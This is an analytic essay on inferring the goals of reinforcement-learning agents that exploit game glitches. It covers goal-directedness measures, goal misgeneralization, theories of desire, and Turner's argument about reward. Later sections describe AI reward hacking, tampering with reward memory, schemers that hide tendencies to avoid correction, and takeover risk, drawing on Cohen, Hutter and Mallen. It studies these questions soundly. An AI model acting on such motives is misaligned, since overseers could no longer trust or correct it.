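These results depend on the list of goals. If "run in circles" had been on it, the circling triangle could have come out as an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this and hold that any physical system can be described either way, with the probability reflecting the observer's background knowledge and biases. To make the list less arbitrary, they suggest including every computable goal and giving less weight to those that take longer to describe. This removes most of the triviality problem in complicated environments, because a goal that lists the policy's own moves takes about as long to describe as the policy.

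The invented game is too small for that remedy. Four moves, each chosen from four options, take only 8 bits to write down, and a description of a glitch is unlikely to be much shorter. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to Orseau and colleagues in *Discovering Agents*, arguing that there is nothing to compress when only a few behaviours are possible. They also object that the comparison uses only what the system actually did.

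### One move as evidence

An example shows how much changing the game matters. Suppose the agent either follows a routine or has the goal of causing the glitch. At each step, it makes the move that fits its routine or goal with probability 0.9, and each of the other three moves with probability of about 0.033.

In the unchanged game, the first move is "left" with probability 0.9 under both hypotheses. Observing that move therefore doesn't change the odds between them, even after a million more runs.

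Now change the game so that the glitch needs "right" as its first move, and let the agent know. The routine still gives "left" a probability of 0.9, but the glitch goal gives it only 0.033. If the agent plays "left", the odds shift towards the routine by

$$\frac{0.9}{0.033} \approx 27$$

to 1. An observer who began undecided should now give the routine a probability of 27/28, or about 96 percent. One who began at ten to one in favour of the goal should end at 2.7 to 1 in favour of the routine. If the agent plays "right" instead, the odds shift by 27 to 1 towards the goal, and if it jumps they don't move at all.

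The figure of 27 assumes that the agent knows about the change. If there is an even chance that it doesn't, the probability of "left" under the glitch goal is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.033 \approx 0.47$, and the observation favours the routine by less than 2 to 1. If the agent certainly doesn't know, as with a frozen policy without memory, the ratio is back to 1.

The problem of triviality returns if we add the hypothesis that the agent's goal is to play left, left, jump, right. Under this hypothesis, the probability of "left" is 0.9 both before and after the change. No change in what the moves bring about can separate this hypothesis from the hypothesis that the agent is following a routine, so the observer's odds between the two stay the same. They are better treated as one hypothesis with two names. The claim that the exploit is the agent's goal is testable only if the goal is an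 effect of the moves rather than the moves themselves.

### Acting differently when actions have different effects

Kenton and colleagues build this kind of change into their definition of an agent, which is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse in the middle of three squares can go left or right, but it slips the wrong way on ice a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it 70 percent of the time by going right and 30 percent by going left. If the cheese is now usually on the left, a mouse that is aware of this goes left, and that adjustment makes it an agent. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping water, but it isn't an agent because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

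This definition excludes the trivial goal directly. A system that only repeats its own moves would repeat them whatever they brought about.

Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent because it adapts to the effects of actions. If the bug in the invented game had required right, right, jump, left from the start, REINFORCE would have strengthened those moves instead. The learned policy, they write, generally isn't an agent, because once frozen it won't adapt if the effects of its actions change. They treat thermostats the same way, counting a thermostat together with its design process as an agent. The thermostat would keep switching on a heater that had started to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known.

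For the sixteen-logit table, this means the learner and the table together are an agent that adapts to whatever brings reward, while the trained table alone has no goal. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. People who watch training see something purposeful because the system they are watching includes the learner.

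But people who ask about a trained agent's goal usually want to know what the policy will do after training ends, and knowing that the training process pursued reward doesn't tell them that. The words "in general" also matter. A language model with fixed weights still meets the definition if it reads about a change and then picks different moves.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

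MacDermott and colleagues make Dennett's standard a matter of degree. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better than chance we can predict a policy by assuming that it optimises a given utility function, which is a rule that assigns values to outcomes.

The calculation allows for agents that are good or bad at what they do. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, it finds the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible. From this family, it takes the member $\pi'$ that best predicts the actual policy $\pi$ and subtracts how well pure chance would have done:

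$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_t \left( \log \pi'(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|} \right) \right]$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of available moves. In the paper's example, a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because MEG depends on how unlikely the result is to be an accident.

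In the invented game, a random policy produces the sequence once in 256 runs on average. For a utility function that values only the glitch, a policy that always triggers it has a MEG of $\ln 256 \approx 5.55$, the highest possible value for four moves. The sixteen-logit table's MEG starts at 0, rises to 0.09 after the bug has been rewarded once and 1.09 after three times, and reaches 5.55 when the table plays the sequence every time. If every run that began with "left" had triggered the bug, a perfect policy would have a MEG of only $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, because a random policy would succeed a quarter of the time. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a small grid with a cliff along one side. When they enlarged the target area, an optimal policy's MEG for the task fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

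The table therefore gets the highest possible value, even though its actions don't depend on the room. As MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, this is because MEG measures prediction only under the conditions in which the policy was observed. If we change the sequence that triggers the glitch to right, right, jump, left and recalculate, the value falls from 5.55 to 0.004 for a policy that replays the old sequence but stays at 5.55 for one that switches to the new sequence. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changes like this might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but they leave that to future work.

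MEG also depends on which outcomes the utility function is allowed to value. If it can value the policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the triviality problem again. "Measuring Goal-Directedness" avoids this by leaving the actions out, and mentions penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. It also proves that when an agent affects a distant target only through an intermediate step, MEG is at least as high for the intermediate step as for the target. In the invented game, the moves affect the points only through what happens in the room, so MEG can never rank the points above the event that earns them.

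In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from problems like these that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a measurement only shows how well a formal model fits a system. Some of their examples are less damaging than they suggest. They imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so moving at random is as good as any other choice. But if every move leads to the same utility, the most random policy is pure chance and MEG is zero. In a similar case, where the grid has no cheese, Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the maximum, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That seems harmless if we read the number as MacDermott and colleagues do, as evidence about a goal. If every sequence of actions in a room triggered the bug, the agent's behaviour there would give no evidence about whether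 it wanted to trigger it.

Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The agent in the invented game might aim to cause the glitch, to cause it in this particular room, or to cause it before the run ends. An experimenter could distinguish the first two by putting the same bug in a second room, but the goals could always be refined further. Any answer about which goal an agent has therefore depends on which alternatives somebody thought to compare. The objection applies less to whether the agent has a goal or a routine, since all three versions of the glitch goal predict new moves when the glitch requires them.

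### Goal misgeneralization

The best-known experiments on agents that seem to have learned the wrong goal involve no bug. In goal misgeneralization, an agent that did well in training remains competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what was rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines this with the Bayesian comparison above. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new environment and the goal-based descriptions predict its behaviour better than the mechanical ones.

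Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 and is the only source of reward. During training, which ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still got through the levels skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and went to the end. The reward was correct, but getting the coin and going right had always coincided in training, so the reward could not favour one over the other. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

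In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with random coin positions. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, only slightly more than the 55.50 percent for a policy that picks at random among three rightward moves. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Their proprietary method raised the figure to 71.70 percent, after exploring test levels without reward and getting one bit of human feedback about which of two candidate reward functions was right.

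Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their agent was heading right or toward the wall where the coin used to be. They made the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Their training method uses a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the policy. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to those values. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

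None of this establishes that going right is a goal in the sense of the previous section. The agent could be following a very good routine, such as "move right, and jump when something is in the way". A better test would be to swap the controls and give the agent a way to find out. Langosco and colleagues calculated the probabilities from their definition, but for scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that went straight to the goal's old position had a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent, compared with 0.0674 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route and then followed it. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

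*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition that avoids the calculation. A model meets it if it still has the capabilities needed for the intended task, but its behaviour in the new setting fits some other goal and not the intended one. The paper states that the model need not represent this other goal internally or have a "desire" to pursue it. A sufficiently versatile routine could therefore qualify, so a finding of goal misgeneralization does not settle whether an agent has a routine or a goal.

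One of Shah and colleagues' examples comes closer to settling whether an agent is pursuing reward, because the agent could observe its past reward. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it was sometimes accompanied by a bot that knew the order. When the researchers paired it with a bot that always took a wrong order, it kept following the bot despite repeated penalties and did far worse than a random policy. This is evidence that it wasn't pursuing reward, though in training it may never have needed to learn that a partner could be wrong.

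### Before and after the bug is repaired

Exploiting a glitch during training is not goal misgeneralization. In the invented game, the agent that uses the exploit scores extremely well on the reward it was trained on. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by score, since an agent that exploits a badly specified reward scores highly and one that misgeneralizes scores poorly. Shah and colleagues distinguish them by whether the feedback is correct. In specification gaming it is wrong, as when the game gives a reward of 100 for a bug, while in goal misgeneralization it is correct but fits more than one goal, as when the coin is always on the right.

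An exploit can lead to misgeneralization later. Suppose the developers fix the bug, freeze the policy and put the agent back in the room. Points still count as reward, but the agent can now earn them only by reaching the exit. If it goes to the exit, nothing has gone wrong. If it keeps trying to trigger the bug even though it could reach the exit, it earns 0 instead of 10 and has misgeneralized, because it is using its skills to pursue something that no longer earns reward.

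Repeating the four moves after the repair would not be enough to show this. The moves could be a routine, and they fit the goal of triggering the glitch only trivially, because no policy can trigger it any more. Shah and colleagues look for a non-trivial task at which the agent does nearly as well as possible, so the experimenter needs a task that is still achievable after the repair. One such task is reaching the spot where the bug used to be and performing the sequence there, which the experimenter could test by starting the agent in other parts of the room. An agent that plays left, left, jump, right from wherever it stands has kept a habit, while one that makes its way around obstacles to the spot before performing the sequence is doing what the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin to the end of the level.

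## Which outcome the goal is about: the moves, the glitch, the score or the reward

Suppose the agent in the invented game passes the test for a goal. When the glitch needs different moves and the agent can find that out, it plays the new moves. It must then be after something that the moves bring about, but they set off a whole chain of events:

four moves → glitch → points → reward signal → weight update → the policy stays in use

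The weight update strengthens whatever in the network produced the moves. Developers tend to keep policies that score well, so the policy stays in use. A goal could name any link after the moves. (A goal of making the moves themselves would be a routine under another name.)

An experimenter can test which outcome the agent wants by breaking one link in the chain from moves to glitch to points to reward, and letting the agent know. If the break comes before the outcome the agent wants, its old moves no longer bring that outcome about, and it should try something else. If the break comes later, the agent has no reason to change what it does. Making the glitch worthless breaks the link between the glitch and the points. Giving the reward for waiting, instead of for scoring, breaks the link between the points and the reward signal.

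The last two links need further tests. Suppose the developers announce that for one run they will compute the reward as usual but switch off the learner. An agent that wants reward in the current run will still trigger the glitch, while an agent that cares only about how its weights change has no reason to. Or suppose they announce that they will delete any policy that triggers the glitch, though doing so still earns a reward of 100. An agent that cares only about reward in the current run triggers the glitch anyway. An agent that wants to stay in use, or to collect more reward in later runs, goes to the exit.

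The chain also has a side branch, the on-screen counter, which the learner never reads. An agent's goal could be a high number on that counter. As long as earning points is the only way to raise the number, this agent will behave exactly like one whose goal is points. If a trick could make the counter show 999 without adding any points, only the agent whose goal is a high number on the counter would have a reason to use it.

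### Earlier in the chain, or narrower in scope

Causing a glitch could be called a less abstract goal than getting reward, in two senses. The glitch comes earlier in the causal chain, and the goal is narrower in scope, since it covers one trick in one game rather than anything that produces reward. These senses are easy to confuse because the most familiar descriptions of the agent's goal, that it wants this particular glitch or that it wants reward wherever it can get it, differ in both.

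But an agent could want to break games in general, whether or not that pays. Its goal would be early in the chain and broad. Another agent could want the reward signal, but only when it recognises this room, which makes its goal late and narrow. Two tests separate all four agents, provided each agent knows the facts:

| What the agent wants | Known room: the glitch stops paying | New room: a different bug pays 100, the exit pays 10 |
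|---|---|---|
| This glitch, in this room | Triggers the glitch | No preference |
| Any glitch, in any room | Triggers the glitch | Triggers the new bug |
| Reward, but only in this room | Takes the exit | No preference |
| Reward anywhere | Takes the exit | Triggers the new bug |

Tests in the known room show whether the agent's goal is the moves, the glitch, the score or the reward, while tests in a new room show how broad that goal is. So a researcher who sees an agent exploit new bugs in new games learns that its goal is broad, but can't yet conclude that it wants reward. And an agent that gives up the glitch when it stops earning reward might still have no interest in what earns reward elsewhere.

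### An argument for the glitch

Someone who thinks that the agent's goal is the glitch, and not reward, could argue from three premises:

1. The policy reliably causes the glitch.
2. It goes on causing the glitch when circumstances vary.
3. "It wants the glitch" predicts its behaviour better than "it wants reward".

The first premise is true in the invented game by the end of training, though it was false of the record-setting Q\*bert policy, which triggered its bug in 8 of 30 games. But reliability is no more evidence that the goal is the glitch than that it is one of the other links. An agent that causes the glitch in 99 percent of runs also raises the score by 100 points and receives a reward of 100 in those runs.

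Whether the second premise helps depends on what varies. If the agent starts from another corner or meets an obstacle and still reaches the bug, it isn't replaying a fixed list of moves. But the glitch still produces points and reward in all these variations, so the agent reaches those just as steadily. Distinguishing the glitch from them as the goal would require variations in which the glitch happens but produces neither, and training in the invented game contains none.

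The argument depends on the third premise, which is false on the training runs alone, because describing the goal as the glitch and describing it as points predict the same moves. Some ways of measuring prediction make the glitch look better than it should. The measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose, for example, can never rank points above the glitch, even for an agent that cares only about points. A general preference for the nearer link in the chain from moves to reward would also favour the moves over the glitch, and the goal would then be only a routine of moves.

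The third premise could still be true of an agent that has faced the right choice. Suppose the room contains a second bug that is just as easy to trigger and also pays 100, and the agent knows about both. An agent that wants the original glitch picks it, say, 90 percent of the time. An agent that wants reward has no reason to prefer either, so it picks the original half the time. If the agent picks the original in ten runs out of ten, the odds shift towards the glitch by

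$$\left( \frac{0.9}{0.5} \right)^{10} \approx 357$$

to 1. This assumes that an indifferent agent chooses afresh in every run. A reward-seeking agent that settles ties by doing what it did last time would also pick the original ten times, and then the ten runs would count for little more than one. Paying 110 for the second bug removes the tie. An agent that knows this and still prefers the original is giving up reward for the sake of the glitch.

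### Means and ends

Perhaps both descriptions are true. A woman running for a bus wants to catch it and also to get to work. In the same way, the agent could want the glitch because it brings points, and the points because they bring reward.

*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) sets out the terms philosophers use for different kinds of desire. An intrinsic desire is for something for its own sake, an instrumental desire is for something for the sake of something else, and a realizer desire is for a particular instance of a kind of thing one wants. An agent that wants reward could have an instrumental desire for the glitch. An agent that wants to break games could have a realizer desire for it, since using this glitch is one way to break a game.

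So "it wants the glitch" and "it wants reward" can both be true. They conflict when each is about what the agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental desire should disappear once the means stops serving the end. If the woman hears that her office is closed, she can stop running, and if she runs anyway, she wanted something else, such as the exercise. While the glitch earns reward every time, the agent acts the same whichever of the two it wants for its own sake. Which one it wants can affect its behavior once the developers repair the scoring or put it in a different game.

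### The frog and the fly

Philosophers of mind have a long-running dispute about frogs that has the same structure. A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In its pond these are mostly flies, which are food. Some state in the frog's brain connects what it sees to the flick of its tongue. It could represent a fly, or food, or just a small, dark, moving thing. As Bergman remarks, it doesn't seem to represent pellets from a BB gun, although a pellet might well set it off.

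A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if its state means "food", but if the state means "small, dark, moving thing", the frog has seen correctly and had bad luck. In the same way, whether an agent is mistaken when it exploits a glitch that no longer brings reward depends on what its goal is about.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that in teleological theories, also called teleosemantics, what a state represents depends on its function. These theories usually define that function as whatever natural selection, or a similar process, favoured the state for doing. Some proponents count learning and conditioning as similar processes, so reinforcement training could plausibly count too. David Papineau applies the idea to desires, arguing that a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it.

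This rules out side effects. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive. If the screen flashes whenever the glitch occurs, the flash is like the thump, because training would have reinforced the moves even without the flash.

In an example from the encyclopedia, a gene changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, which lets the animal take up more oxygen, move to higher ground, find richer pasture and so have more young. Selection favoured the gene because of all these effects. Training likewise strengthened the exploit because it caused the glitch, which led to the points and then the reward, so this history does not single out one of them as the goal. Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander each add a way to narrow the choice, and their additions give different results for the agent.

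Dretske holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. His problem case is a marine bacterium whose tiny internal magnets steer it down towards sediment without oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can steer it up instead, killing it. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. In 1986 he proposed that a creature represents the more distant thing (here, low oxygen) only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearer signs could be what it represents.

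In the invented game, this suggests that an agent that can keep learning new sources of points is aiming at points. If it has only ever had one source, its goal may still be the glitch. Barry Loewer objected that a creature's list of signs is complete once it dies and stops learning. A policy's list is complete as soon as its developers freeze it. Dretske later dropped the requirement for representation in general, but kept it for the kind that can explain behaviour.

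Millikan interprets a representation by looking at the systems that use it and asking what had to be true when that use helped. The frog's prey-catching system fed the frog's ancestors only when the tongue landed on food, so the representation means "frog food". Training strengthened the exploit only when reward followed, since a glitch with a return of zero would not have changed the weights. Millikan's approach therefore suggests that the goal is about the reward.

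Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, to show what is wrong with Millikan's theory. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb a hill to look at something red, such as the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. In Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if somebody plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly walk over to it.

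The glitch corresponds to the red that the kimu sees, and reward corresponds to the absence of snorf. A policy whose only input is the screen has never observed the reward signal, much as the kimu has never seen a snorf. Millikan accepts the result for the kimu, and Carolyn Price defends it on the grounds that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red flowers. Avoiding snorf does better explain why kimu climb hills at all, but it gives the wrong prediction about the flag.

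Neander's theory gives the right answer about the flag. She argues that selection can favour a system for responding to something only if the system is sensitive to it. A frog's eye can't detect nutrition, so the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving. To avoid concluding that it represents light on the retina, she adds that the frog responds to the light as a means of responding to the object. A network that receives only pictures could therefore represent the room, the glitch or the counter, but not the reward signal. The theory no longer rules out the reward signal if the agent receives its reward as an input or reads about how its training works. It also covers only perception, and people can want things they have no way of sensing, such as a good reputation after their death.

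*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports an apparent consensus that no proposed solution to the frog problem is convincing. Daniel Dennett thinks it harmless if there is no definite answer for a frog, and Papineau thinks there is none for creatures that lack separate beliefs and desires. There may also be no definite answer for a small policy network if two descriptions of its goal fit its behaviour equally well under every possible cut of the chain.

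An agent's goal can differ from what its training rewarded, which is a larger difficulty for anyone who wants to infer the goal from the training. The CoinRun agent was rewarded in training only for reaching coins, but it ran past them. A network might also have no training history at all. If a random number generator happened to produce the trained network's exact weights, that network would behave like the trained one in every test, but teleological theories would deny it any goal because no process selected it. Philosophers know the human version of this case as Swampman, a perfect double of a living person that comes into existence by chance.

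### Desire as whatever drives learning

In the philosophers Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly's theory, as Pober summarises it, to desire something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers reinforcement learning. On this view, if a dance partner's smile makes a beginner more likely to repeat the step he has just made, he desires the smile or the approval it signifies.

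On this view, a tendency to act is not enough for desire. Pober recalls Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he comes across, but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. The man doesn't seem to want the radios on. A critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Schroeder's 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire* gives his main argument on this point, which is that habits and intentions also move people to act, so the power to cause action cannot be what makes something a desire.

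In the invented game, the training code turns points into reward, so the learner responds to points. If we apply Schroeder's theory to the whole training setup, the setup desires points, and did so before any run reached the bug. The glitch is only a means of getting points. The setup does not desire the reward signal either. In Schroeder's account of the brain, representations of desired things feed a learning signal that dopamine cells send out, and the desire is for those things rather than the signal.

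The desire also belongs to the policy and the learner together. After the developers switch the learner off, points no longer trigger learning, so the desire is gone. The frozen policy still runs to the bug, and in this theory it has become like the man with the radios.

Pober revises the theory in a way that matters for trained agents. The brain's reward system tracks both the reward it is receiving and the reward it expects, and Pober identifies desires with the expectations. In one of Pober's examples, Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, but tries them out of politeness and loves them. It would be odd to say she desired frog legs before the first bite just because her brain was ready to treat the taste as a reward.

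The two versions give different answers for CoinRun. Touching the coin triggered the learning signal, so by Schroeder's standard the system desired coins. The critic's expected reward was highest at the end wall, so by Pober's standard the system desired to be there. Pober's version fits the agent's behavior better, but not perfectly, because the agent kept running through the wall when it could. Pober's theory can't be applied to the plain REINFORCE learner in the invented game, which has no critic or baseline and so no expectations of reward.

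Late in the book comes the claim that a hungry child wants food only as a means to something it wants for its own sake, which is to keep its blood sugar and similar quantities at their set levels. The reviewer calls this a stretch because it replaces what the child wants with a biological explanation of why children want food. Someone who infers that an agent wants reward from the fact that reward shaped it makes the same substitution, and the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* objects to that inference.

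### An agent that has to interpret its reward

The policy in the invented game never observes its reward. Other agents might observe theirs and try to work out from it what they are supposed to achieve. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse a formal, idealised agent of this kind in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. People send the agent a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, and leave it to work out what that is. The agent may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

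The invented game can show why. Suppose the agent has one hypothesis that it is rewarded for points and another that it is rewarded for whatever number is in the training setup's memory. The two quantities are equal in every ordinary run, so both hypotheses fit those runs equally well.

Now suppose the agent discovers moves that would write 1,000 into the memory without adding any points. If points are what count, tampering earns 0. If the stored number counts, it earns 1,000. The exploit earns 100 either way. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent gives to the stored number, and $n$ the number of runs it has left. Trying the tampering once costs 100 if the agent is wrong, and gains 900 in every remaining run if it is right, so the attempt is worthwhile when

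$$q \cdot 900n > (1 - q) \cdot 100, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{1}{9n + 1}$$

$q$ has to exceed 10 percent with one run left, but only about 0.011 percent with 1,000 runs left. If the tampering works, the agent observes a reward of 1,000, which counts against the points. No observed reward could count against the stored number, because the observed reward is always the stored number.

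In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter argue that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this sort would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. How far that applies to trained policies depends on whether they treat reward as evidence about what to pursue. A policy trained with REINFORCE need not do so. It isn't explicitly given the task of interpreting a reward, and its weights may already steer it to the glitch or the counter. Cohen and colleagues show what an agent could never learn from its reward, but not whether a given policy is trying to learn anything from it.

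An outside experimenter is better placed than the agent, and can separate the two quantities to see which one the agent pursues.

### Mallen's causal graph

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen uses a causal chain like the one above to compare motives. His example is an AI that writes code. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that grades the output. In his graph, the AI's actions lead to the passed tests and the score, which together lead to the reward. The reward leads to influence on how the AI behaves once it is in use, and that influence has further consequences, such as long-term power.

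Mallen defines a motive for an outcome as a pattern in the AI's computation that favours actions the AI believes will lead to that outcome. To estimate how training will treat a motive, he places its target on the graph and asks whether pursuing the target would also cause the motive to gain influence. The target doesn't have to be a cause of the reward. He gives the example of an AI that wants a high reward figure in the log files, which the learner never reads. If the AI's best option is to pass more tests, its motive gains influence, since passing tests raises both the logged figure and the real reward. If the AI edits the log files instead, the motive gains no influence. Similarly, in the invented game, training would favour an agent that wants high digits on the screen until the agent found out how to paint them.

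Mallen identifies three families of motives that training in this simplified picture favours as much as possible. Fitness-seekers want influence over the AI's later behaviour, or something just before it in the chain, such as reward. Schemers want something later in the chain and pursue the influence as a means to it. The third family is what he calls kludges, which are collections of narrow motives that together earn the maximum reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a later restatement, describes the parts of a kludge as more distant motives. For a platform game with many rooms, a kludge could combine "cause the glitch in the room that has it" with "take the exit everywhere else".

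All three families can produce identical behaviour in training, but Mallen expects their behaviour to differ afterwards because each motive favours actions that serve its own target. To predict what an AI will do in a new situation, he suggests drawing a new graph of what the AI believes about that situation and finding the actions that lead to the target. In a room with an unfamiliar bug worth 1,000 points, a competent reward-seeker that knows about the bug has a reason to trigger it, and would tamper with the reward signal for the same reason if it could. An agent with the kludge goes to the exit. Mallen thinks an AI with motives fitted to its training tasks is unlikely to be good at pursuing unprecedented strategies, but he adds that much depends on which motives it has, and that some combinations could favour taking over the world if the chance arose.

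A kludge does badly in new training environments for the same reason, so varied training may strengthen broad motives. *Physics of RL* formalises this idea in a toy model. The graph shows which motives training would favour, but not which ones an AI will end up with. Mallen notes that many current models probably finish training without learning some of the hacks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them.

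He also proposes a test to distinguish motives that lie close together on the graph. Developers credibly offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. An AI that wants reward accepts, even though it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency away, whereas an AI that wants to keep its influence declines, because accepting would expose it. The test is a practical version of the threat of deletion in the invented game.

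None of this settles whether a narrow motive is a goal or a routine. Mallen's definition allows a motive to be aimed at an action itself, such as closing every bracket that the code opens, and he accepts that any behaviour can therefore be described as a set of motives. He considers this an advantage because one model can then cover both goal-directed and habitual behaviour, and he doesn't claim that anything inside the network is structured like a motive. Saying that an agent has a narrow motive to cause the glitch may therefore mean only that it has a routine. To find out whether it has a goal or a routine, an experimenter still has to change the moves that the glitch requires.

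An exploit may also come from a mistaken belief. Suppose a well-meaning AI gets less reward because it refuses to hard-code the answer to a faulty test. Mallen suggests in a footnote that training might then change what the AI believes rather than what it wants, so that it thinks the developers want hard-coded answers. The agent in the invented game could likewise be trying to play as the designers intended, but believe that left, left, jump, right is part of the design. It would then use the exploit in every training run. We could test for this by convincing the agent that the 100 points are a mistake while still awarding them. If it then walks to the exit for 10 points, it never wanted the glitch, the points or the reward for their own sake.

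## The argument that training teaches exploits and not a desire for reward

An agent that wants reward must have acquired that want somehow. In the invented game, the learner multiplies the reward into an update and then discards it, and nothing in this procedure tells the policy that reward exists. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, built a general argument on this fact in 2022. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* concludes that agents trained this way will probably not come to value their reward signal for its own sake, above everything else. For an agent that has found a glitch, the argument runs like this:

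1. In policy-gradient training, reward affects the policy only by changing its weights.
2. Each change strengthens the computation that led up to the reward.
3. When the agent ran into the bug, that computation dealt with the screen and the moves, and not with reward.
4. So training gives the agent the exploit, and not a wish for reward.

Turner gives the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as that the shop is nearby, that it will be fun to see everyone, and how to take out a wallet. Thoughts about reward become stronger only if the person was having them, perhaps by thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be. Similarly, if someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin, the robot's network is processing trash and bins while it works. The robot may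 later learn that the button causes the updates, but Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because no update has ever strengthened a plan to do so.

He also asks why anyone would expect thoughts about reward to take hold early in training. If the robot always works in a blue room, we could just as well expect it to act because it thinks the walls will be blue. This comparison is limited because the walls stay blue whatever the robot does, while the reward depends on its actions. Predicting reward can therefore help the network choose actions that earn more of it.

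### Choosing reward over the task

Turner's essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, as a person might choose the pleasure of pizza over the pizza itself. The agent does not have to represent reward internally or search for ways to get it.

This definition can be too broad when applied to a glitch. The designers of the invented game wanted the agent to reach the exit. Suppose they stop rewarding the exit. The agent can now complete the task without reward or trigger the glitch for a reward of 100, and it triggers the glitch. The sixteen-logit table does the same, so it meets the definition even though it represents nothing. To exclude the table, the word "reliably" must cover cases in which reward comes from somewhere other than the learned exploit. If waiting four times earned the reward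 instead, the table would still play left, left, jump, right.

### What an update strengthens

The essay originally relied on the premise that an update strengthens the computation that led to the reward, but in November 2022 Turner added a note acknowledging that this isn't true in general. The revised text makes the weaker claim that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.

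A small calculation shows how the original claim can fail. Take a one-move version of the room, in which "left" alone pays 100, and give each move $a$ the logit

$$z_a = u_a + v f_a$$

Here $u_a$ is a weight that belongs to this room, like the weights in the table. The number $f_a$ is 1 if the network predicts that move $a$ will bring reward, and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $v$ sets how much such predictions count in any room. All the weights start at zero, so the policy ignores its own predictions and plays at random. Suppose it correctly predicts that "left" pays, and happens to play "left". The update to $v$ is proportional to

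$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(\text{left})}{\partial v} = f_{\text{left}} - \sum_b p_b f_b = 1 - 0.25 = 0.75$$

With the same learning rate as before, $v$ rises from 0 to 0.75, exactly as much as the room's own weight for "left". The prediction now affects future choices, even though it played no part in this one. In an unfamiliar room, where the other weights are still zero, the probability of playing a move that is predicted to bring reward rises from 0.25 to $e^{0.75}/(e^{0.75}+3) \approx 0.41$, so the policy has moved slightly towards seeking reward in general.

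If the network makes no predictions about reward, $v$ stays at zero. If it predicts reward for the wrong move, $v$ falls by 0.25. So the change in $v$ depends on whether the network already contains an accurate prediction of reward when the bug produces reward.

In game-playing agents, the policy often shares most of its network with a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic usually rates situations rather than single moves, so the policy would still have to compute which move leads to a highly rated situation. Turner's claim that the agent's computation had nothing to do with reward is most plausible for plain REINFORCE, which has no critic, and least plausible for language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

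### Selection for reward

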